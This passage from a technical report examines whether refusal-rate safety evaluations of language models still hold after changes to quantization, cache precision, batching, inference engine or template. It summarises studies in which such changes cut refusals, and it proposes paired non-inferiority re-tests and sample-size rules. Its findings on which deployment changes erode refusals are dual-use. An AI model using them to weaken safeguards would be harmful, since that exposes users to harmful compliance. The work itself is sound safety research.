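Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights on 520 harmful instructions. When a program counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases, 4-bit weights lowered refusals by 4.7 points on average. The researchers then corrected the program's counts using 100 replies labelled by two people. The corrected drop was 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points.

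The averages combine models with very different results. SmolLM2 1.7B's refusal rate fell by 18.5 percentage points by the program's count, while four of the eight models showed no significant change. The correction also assumes that the program makes the same kinds of error on 4-bit and 16-bit replies. A difference of 2.6 percentage points in those errors would erase the rise in harmful compliance, and the sample of 100 is too small to rule that out.

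Abbas and colleagues first used a simpler version of the phrase detector, which missed one model family's refusals because they contained typographic apostrophes where the detector's list had straight ones. If a change of stack makes a model phrase its refusals differently, such a detector shows a change in safety that hasn't happened.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), which covers 51 combinations of six models and several number formats, reports the largest safety losses. In nine combinations, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same or improved. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, both of which rely on sample text. No Q4_K_M copy changed the refusal rate by more than 2.7 points when a judge model counted the refusals.

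Quantization may not explain all of these losses, because the software changed along with the format. Kadadekar ran the GGUF copies through Ollama, the AWQ copies through AutoAWQ and the GPTQ copies through AutoGPTQ. A difference in chat templates, for instance, could also reduce refusals. The quality score of Llama 3.2 1B rose by more than 8 points with both AWQ and GPTQ, which would be an unexpected effect of rounding.

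Kadadekar and Kaya both tested Llama 3.2 3B. In Kadadekar's tests, its refusals fell by more than 20 points with each compression method. Kaya used jailbreaks instead of plain requests, and compliance rose by only 1.0 point with AWQ and fell by 5.2 with GPTQ. Running the original and compressed weights in one engine, with identical prompt tokens, would show how much of the drop in Kadadekar's tests comes from the weights.

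Engines can also quantize their cache of intermediate results. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured the effect using 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The last three columns give the share of the original refusals that turned into compliance.

| Model | Refusals, 16-bit cache | Refusals, 4-bit cache | Lost at 8 bits | Lost at 4 bits | Lost at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
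| Gemma 2 9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 2.4% | 5.3% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 51.9% | 49.7% | 3.0% | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.6% | 33.4% | 6.1% | 20.2% | 82.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.5% | 38.4% | 10.0% | 15.8% | 95.8% |

A 4-bit cache changed the refusal rates of these five models by at most 2.2 percentage points. Mixtral's refusals rose from 120 to 123, but it complied with 19 of the requests it had originally refused, so it must have refused 22 that it had not refused before. With a 2-bit cache, the change is systematic, and most refusals disappear in every model in the table.

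The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test by the model's own developer that found almost no difference between formats. Beam refused harmful requests, or steered them towards something harmless, in 88.9% of cases in BF16, 88.5% in NVFP4 (a 4-bit format) and 89.7% in an 8-bit version. These averages rule out a collapse like Mixtral's at 2 bits, but many flips could have cancelled out.

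With 4-bit weights and caches, some results therefore show large losses in safety, some show no visible change, and some show gains. This agrees with an earlier audit of 66 quantized models, cited by Kaya, in which no quantization method was consistently the safest.

### Batch effects and quantization in the same models

Comparing percentages across these studies is risky because the prompts differ. For example, requests with a prefilled start are by design close to the boundary between refusal and compliance, so more of them switch from one to the other. Abbas and colleagues provide a better comparison because they measured both effects with the same models and the same 520 instructions.

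They ran the instructions in batches of eight, once in the original order and once shuffled, so each instruction was batched with different ones. In 16-bit format, shuffling changed one of SmolLM2 1.7B's labels and seven of Gemma 3 1B's. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits changed about 146 and 92, respectively. For these two models, 4-bit weights changed at least 13 times as many labels as shuffling did. Kadadekar's batching paper likewise describes quantization effects as much larger than batch effects on the same stack.

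The effects of batching and quantization can also combine. LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method, rounds the model's activations as well as its weights, which can turn a tiny difference between two batches into a full rounding step. With this method, shuffling the prompts changed 35 of SmolLM2's labels and 50 of Gemma's. A team that compared one run of a 16-bit model with one run of an 8-bit model would attribute some of these changes to quantization, although a different prompt order would have produced different changes.

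SmolLM2's results contain both noise and a systematic change. Of the 35 labels that depended on the order, 15 were refusals only in the original order and 20 only in the shuffled one, a nearly even split. The 8-bit version refused more often than the 16-bit version in both orders, by 9.2 points in one and 10.0 in the other, so the order hardly affected the size of the shift.

### The objection that sampling is random anyway

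Most services sample tokens at random, so the same question may get a refusal once and an answer the next time, even on an unchanged stack. An engineer could reasonably conclude that rounding differences matter only in tests at temperature 0.

The objection is strong for small differences that have no preferred direction. In the earlier example, two tokens have logits of 14.02 and 14.01, and lowering the first by 0.02 switches the greedy choice. When sampling at a temperature of 0.7 with only these two candidates, the same change lowers the first token's probability from 50.4% to 49.6%. Over many requests, such shifts in both directions roughly cancel out.

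Kaya compared the two sources of variation using the prefilled start and a temperature of 0.7. Two runs of the original Llama 3.2 3B gave different verdicts on 18.9% of requests. A run of the original and a run of its 4-bit copy differed on 19.4%, so by this measure, switching to the 4-bit copy added little to the variation between runs.

For Qwen2.5 3B the two figures were 15.1% and 18.1%, and that increase was not statistically significant either. But under greedy decoding with the same prefilled start, this model's 4-bit copy gave harmful content significantly more often. Sampling flips so many verdicts that counting the flips can hide a systematic change, so an evaluator also has to compare the rates of harmful replies.

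Drawing more samples doesn't correct for a change that affects every draw in the same way. Suppose the two most likely tokens have logits of 20 and 19, and a repetition penalty of 1.1 applies only to the first. At a temperature of 0.7, the first token's probability falls from 81% to 24%. More samples would only give a more precise estimate of the 24%.

The gaps between engines persisted when Pape and colleagues repeated the GSM8K comparison at a temperature of 0.7. The gap between the best and worst engine stayed at about 16 points for the DeepSeek model and shrank only from 10.2 to 8.7 points for Llama. Ollama had the lowest score for both models, as it had under greedy decoding. These are mathematics scores, and the jailbreak results are for greedy decoding only, but a penalty or a wrong template changes the probabilities of the tokens in a refusal in the same way as those in a mathematics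 answer.

Temperature can systematically affect harmfulness scores. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Llama-based models always had a higher average harmfulness score at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while Mistral-based models showed no clear difference. Evaluating a Llama-based model at temperature 0 could therefore make it look safer than it is for users who get answers sampled at a higher temperature.

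Differences between two engines' kernels fall between these cases. An engine may round the same way every time it runs a given prompt, so repeating the request doesn't remove the difference. Across many prompts, though, the flips tend to go in both directions, as they did when Kübler and colleagues replaced vLLM with transformers. It is less clear whether refusals also flip in both directions, because the 4.7-point gap between SGLang and vLLM is based on so few requests.

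All of these measurements concern accidental differences. Researchers have also shown that someone can exploit differences between platforms deliberately.

### Larger models and agents

Apart from Beam, the largest model in these safety comparisons is Mixtral 8x7B, with about 47 billion weights. With an 8-bit cache, it lost a larger share of its refusals than any of the four smaller models in the table, which gives no reason to think that larger models are less affected. But one model isn't enough to establish a trend, and Mixtral's mixture-of-experts design may matter more than its size. Pape and colleagues included two 30-billion-weight models in their main comparison but ran the jailbreak test only on Llama 3.1 8B and the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model.

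No public study appears to compare the refusals of a leading commercial model, such as Claude or GPT, on two known stacks. Outsiders can't run this comparison because they can't choose the hardware or kernels.

No published study appears to compare how often an agent refuses harmful tasks on different stacks. Moonshot's check of tool calls and Artificial Analysis's index compare agents' abilities across providers, but neither measures refusals. Results from plain conversations may not carry over to agents, even on a single stack. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that giving the model web search slightly lowered its rate of refusing or redirecting harmful requests.

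Agents could be more sensitive to the stack than chatbots, because they make many decisions in a row, each building on the last. If each of 50 decisions had an independent 0.16% chance of flipping, about 8% of runs would contain at least one flip. This is only an illustration, since the 0.16% comes from single questions to small models, and most of an agent's decisions don't come close to a refusal. An agent that complies at one step may also refuse at a later one, which would make the final outcome more stable than the individual steps.

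## Deciding whether a safety evaluation carries over to another stack

A team that has a safety result from one stack can decide in five steps whether to rely on it for another:

1. List every difference between the evaluated stack and the deployed stack.
2. Sort the differences by how they could affect the model's answers.
3. Choose the smallest re-test that would reveal the worst plausible effect.
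4. Fix the largest acceptable change before running that test.
5. Write down the verdict, what it covers and what would reopen it.

If the team has a run record for each stack, a program can do most of the first step by comparing the records field by field. An empty field counts as a difference.

The list should include the route by which requests reach the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, maintains Inspect, a program for running evaluations. The institute's documentation, *Model Providers*, describes several differences between routes to the same Claude model. If one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request, Inspect can have another Claude model answer it, but only through Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, the same test would record a refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 also gets an older computer-use tool on Amazon's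 cloud than on Anthropic's API. Since an API version dated October 21, 2026, Anthropic has rejected requests that set a temperature, so a team comparing routes has to average several sampled runs instead of using temperature 0.

### Sorting the differences

What matters most about each difference is whether it could push many answers in the same direction. A new chat template, system prompt, repetition penalty or number format could, whereas a new chip or batch size mostly adds noise.

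Kadadekar recommends testing in a similar order, starting with quantization, then the batch setting, and finally which requests share a batch. Kadadekar calls the approach "exact-stack validation", which means testing refusals with the same batch setting and kernels used to serve users, and including ordinary questions as a control.

Whether a result carries over also depends on the kind of evaluation. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can, for example, help to carry out a cyberattack. The main risk in such a test is that the evaluated stack makes the model look weaker than it is. Ollama's defaults lowered one model's mathematics score by more than 16 points, and a similar fault in a capability test would hide an ability that users of a better-configured stack would get. A capability result can therefore carry over from a stack on which the model performs well to one on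 which it performs worse. The same rule does not apply to refusal results, because a compressed model may be worse at mathematics and also refuse less.

### From the type of change to the re-test

| Change | What could go wrong | Smallest sufficient re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Driver update | The driver may translate kernels differently | Log-probabilities on fixed texts, both read in one pass and generated token by token |
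| New engine version | New defaults, template handling or kernels | Settings and prompt tokens, then log-probabilities, then a paired refusal test |
| New GPU type | Different rounding throughout | Log-probabilities, then a paired refusal test |
| Larger batches | More or different near-ties flip | About 50 prompts sent alone and in full batches; a paired test if any verdict changes |
| New template or system prompt | The model reads a different input on every request | The full refusal evaluation, with jailbreaks and harmless requests |
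| New quantization | A fixed error can raise or lower refusals | A paired test with several thousand prompts, including jailbreaks, broken down by category |
| New sampling default or length limit | Token probabilities shift, or replies stop early | None if the operator restores the old value; otherwise the full refusal evaluation |
| Unknown change at a hosted service | Any of the above | Token counts and a statistical test of the text, then a paired refusal test |

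A paired test compares the two stacks' verdicts prompt by prompt. If a small test fails, the team should run a larger one rather than loosen the tolerance.

Most deployed stacks differ from the evaluated one in several ways, and these changes can interact, as batching and 8-bit quantization did in two small models. Testing the complete deployed stack once is therefore better than testing each change separately. The most demanding row of the table determines the size of the test.

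To reduce testing, Kadadekar suggests comparing the text of the replies first and testing further only if the text is unstable or a refusal flips. This works for batching, which leaves most replies unchanged. It would save little testing after a change of attention library, because nearly every such change alters enough text to require further tests.

### Why finding no significant difference is not enough

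Suppose a team sends 100 harmful requests to both stacks. On the deployed stack, three verdicts flip from refusal to compliance and one flips the other way. McNemar's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.31, so the difference isn't statistically significant. But the same data are compatible with the deployed stack complying with five more requests per hundred. Small tests rarely find significant differences, so if a team treats "not significant" as a pass, running a smaller test makes passing easier.

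In a non-inferiority test, the team assumes that the deployed stack is worse than the one evaluated by at least a margin δ, and accepts it only if the data contradict that assumption. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not much worse than the established one.

With b flips towards compliance, c flips towards refusal and n prompts, the estimated increase in compliance is (b − c)/n. The test adds an allowance for chance to get an upper limit:

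U = (b − c)/n + 1.645 × SE,

where SE is the standard error for paired verdicts, calculated from b, c and n as before. The factor 1.645 limits the risk of accepting a stack that is worse by exactly δ to about 5%. The deployed stack passes if U is below δ.

In the example with 100 requests, U is 5.3 percentage points, so the stack fails with any reasonable margin. In the earlier example with 1,000 requests and flips of 28 and 12, U is 2.6 points. That stack fails with a margin of 2 points but passes with a margin of 3, even though the difference is significant under McNemar's test, because a significant difference can still be small enough to accept.

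The team has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it can always find one that the stack passes. A sensible margin follows from the original decision to approve the model. If the team approved a model that refused 93% of harmful requests and would have rejected it at 92%, a one-point margin leaves no room for error in the original measurement. A team that also wants to limit unnecessary refusals needs a separate margin for harmless requests.

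### How many prompts the test needs

Let ψ be the share of prompts whose verdict flips. If the flips go equally in both directions, the standard error is about √(ψ/n). For an 80% chance that an equally safe stack passes, the margin has to be at least 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = 2.487² × ψ / δ² ≈ 6.18 × ψ / δ².

If 2% of prompts flip and the margin is one percentage point, the comparison needs 6.18 × 0.02 / 0.01², or about 1,240, paired prompts, and halving the margin quadruples that number.

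| Share of prompts that flip | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 310 | 1,240 | 4,950 |
| 4.5% | 700 | 2,780 | 11,100 |
| 9% | 1,390 | 5,560 | 22,300 |

The three flip rates are roughly those that Kübler and colleagues measured for a new chip or engine, for 8-bit weights and for FP8. Results on safety prompts may flip at other rates, so a pilot run of a few hundred prompts should come first. A team with only 400 prompts and a 2% flip rate can't expect to pass with a margin below about 1.8 points.

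The calculation assumes that the two stacks are equally safe. If the deployed stack complies with half a percentage point more of the prompts, only half of the one-point margin is left, and the test needs about 4,950 prompts instead of 1,240 for an 80% chance of passing. The number also rises if the results for some prompts tend to change together between stacks, by up to four times if the set has four wordings of each request.

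The formula fails when flips are very rare. At a flip rate of 0.16% and a margin of one point, it gives 99 prompts, which would probably produce no flips at all. The standard error would be zero, so the stack would appear perfect. With no flips among n prompts, the upper 95% limit on the flip rate is about 3/n, so a one-point margin requires about 300 prompts however stable the model is.

### Rare failures

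The same limit applies to failures on a single stack. If a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, because a model with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a service that receives 100,000 similar requests would answer about 1,000 of them. Someone who tries 100 wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Lowering that upper bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 requests without a failure.

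A margin on the average refusal rate can't control changes this small. Kadadekar's three-model study of batching found a corrected flip rate of 0.16%, or about 160 changed outcomes per 100,000 relevant requests, in both directions. How many are harmful depends on the direction of the flips. About 54 would be newly answered requests if the flips split as in the 15-model study, and about 145 if they split as in the study of batch contents. In either case, the refusal rate would move by less than 0.16 percentage points, so the stack would easily pass with a one-point margin.

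A team should therefore keep a separate set of requests where even one harmful answer would be serious, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It can run each request many times on the deployment stack, at the temperature users get. If a new harmful answer appears, the team can delay deployment until an expert has read it.

Adding prompts known to be unstable makes flips easier to find. When Kadadekar repeated part of the three-model study on an enriched subset of prompts, automatic labels changed in 1.68% of safety cases, more than three times the original rate. The failure rate on such a set doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary traffic.

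### Recording the verdict

The verdict should be narrow enough that a reader can tell when it no longer applies. Suppose a team moves its model from H100 to A100 chips, compares 1,240 requests, and finds 14 flips towards compliance and 11 towards refusal. U is 0.9 points, so the stack passes with a margin of one point. The team could write:

> The December 3 refusal result applies to the A100 servers within one percentage point. It covers single English requests answered with BF16 weights, but not agents or long conversations. An expert read all 14 new compliant replies and found that none gave usable help. The test should be repeated after any change to the weights, number format, template, system prompt or engine version, or if the weekly 50-prompt check shows more flips than usual.

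If one of the 14 replies had contained working instructions for a toxin, the team should have stopped even though the average would still have passed.

The team needs to compare each later update with the original evaluation, not just with the previous update. If ten updates each raise the model's compliance rate by 0.9 percentage points, each could pass a check that allows a one-point increase, but together they would raise the rate by nine points. To compare updates with the original, the team has to keep the original verdict for every prompt, and preferably a working copy of the evaluated stack.

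### What official documents require

The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet the safety obligations of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may also show compliance in other ways, and the Commission was due to begin enforcement on August 2, 2026.

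The Code addresses matching stacks most closely in an appendix, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. When developers draw out a model's abilities for testing, they must "match the expected use context", for example with equivalent tools. The glossary suggests documenting the test environment and "the ways in which it diverges from the real-world context". An introductory clause adds that risk assessment should include the surrounding software and the computing resources available at inference time, as far as developers can reasonably foresee them.

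The chapter doesn't mention inference engines, number formats or chat templates. A developer that tests a model with BF16 weights and serves it in FP8 could argue that the use context is the same because the tools and users are the same. A regulator could answer that the developer should document the difference. The regulator's reading fits the glossary better, but it's unclear under either reading whether the developer has to repeat a test.

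Several provisions of the Code (Samwald and colleagues) do support a graded re-test. The Code lets developers reuse earlier assessments that are "still appropriate" and run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define. Developers must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for releasing a model "would no longer hold", which is the last step of the procedure above. If a deliberate change to the model undermines that justification, they must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. The Code's examples of such changes are further training, new tools and more computation at inference. Quantization isn't among them, though the list is open-ended.

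One rule in the Code resembles a non-inferiority test. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model if its scores on capability benchmarks are no higher, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer must also know of no difference in behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. The rule suits dangerous capabilities but can miss a drop in refusals. A 4-bit copy that scores slightly lower and refuses less often would meet the benchmark condition, and the drop in refusals would count only if someone had measured it. The Code gives no number for "negligible".

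*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more specific advice on serving. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. It tells evaluators to "document the provider used and any known serving details" and warns that quantization, engine bugs and wrong chat templates can degrade a model without showing clearly in the overall score. It recommends comparing results on an exploratory set of two to five items with the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps. A set that small could reveal a badly broken stack, but not a shift of a few points. The document excludes refusal tests and most issues specific to agents, doesn't cover how to interpret results, and contains no rule for a stack that changes after the evaluation.

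*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), a draft guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists external validity, meaning how well results apply outside the test, among the draft's design principles. It also quotes a warning that the statistical analysis may not account for "prompt format or task environmental conditions". A confidence interval from one stack has this limitation, because it covers the choice of prompts and the randomness of sampling but not a change of engine. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to run each task several times and under several conditions, and used five runs per task in their own study. Their proposed variations include rephrased prompts and API errors, but not different engines or number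 formats.

Developers report their own tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) checks eight developers' reports of how they drew out their models' abilities against the requirements of the EU Code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it notes that Anthropic varied the amount of computation in its cyber and weapons tests. The comparison uses the Code's examples, which include tools, fine-tuning and prompts but not the serving stack, so a developer could do well on it without stating which engine or number format it tested. The developer of the Beam model went further and published refusal rates for three number formats.

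Independent evaluators have less public guidance. Inspect's documentation explains how routes to a model differ, but not when a result from one route applies to another. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, hosts an outline for a developer's safety framework. The outline is based partly on the EU Code and includes "specific trigger points" for lighter and full evaluations, but it does not describe METR's own testing.

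### The cost objection

Engineers can fairly object that a full safety evaluation takes too long to repeat at every update. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Kadadekar's paper of May 2026 used vLLM 0.19.1, and Qin and colleagues tested version 0.28.0 in the same year. Repeating a 20-day evaluation for each of the nine minor-version updates from 0.19 to 0.28 would have taken 180 business days.

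The objection is much weaker against a graded re-test. A paired test of 1,240 prompts with 500-token replies generates 620,000 tokens per stack. At the speed Thinking Machines Lab measured for Qwen3-8B with vLLM's default kernels, one graphics processor would need about three minutes. Large models, long reasoning and agents need far more computation, but running the test still takes hours or days rather than months. With a 2% flip rate, a person would then have to read about 25 pairs of replies. Most driver updates wouldn't need the paired test, because the log-probabilities would match.

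Evaluations that depend on people, such as expert attacks on a model or studies of whether it helps novices, are still too expensive to repeat for a new chip. A team can instead save the attacks that worked or nearly worked, replay them on the new stack, and repeat the human part only after a change that shifts the results. This is a compromise, because replaying old attacks won't reveal new ones that work only on the new stack.

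### Who can run the re-test

For a closed model, only the developer can compare the evaluated stack with its production servers at every stage. For an open-weight model, each change is best tested by whoever makes it. The publisher of a 4-bit copy can test it once for everyone who downloads it. A hosting company can test its engine, chips and settings, and a company that builds a product can test its system prompt and tools. The original developer can't test thousands of deployments, but it can publish the details of its evaluated stack and its verdict for each prompt, for others to compare with their own.

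Publishing the prompts themselves is harder because a public set of harmful requests could help attackers, and hosting companies could tune their systems to pass it. An independent evaluator could instead keep a private set and run it on each host's service, much as Artificial Analysis does for ability. This would also reduce a conflict of interest, since the company that saves money with a cheaper number format would no longer be the only one to judge whether that format is safe enough. Moonshot's checks for companies that host its models already include most of the tools needed, but would need a test of refusals.
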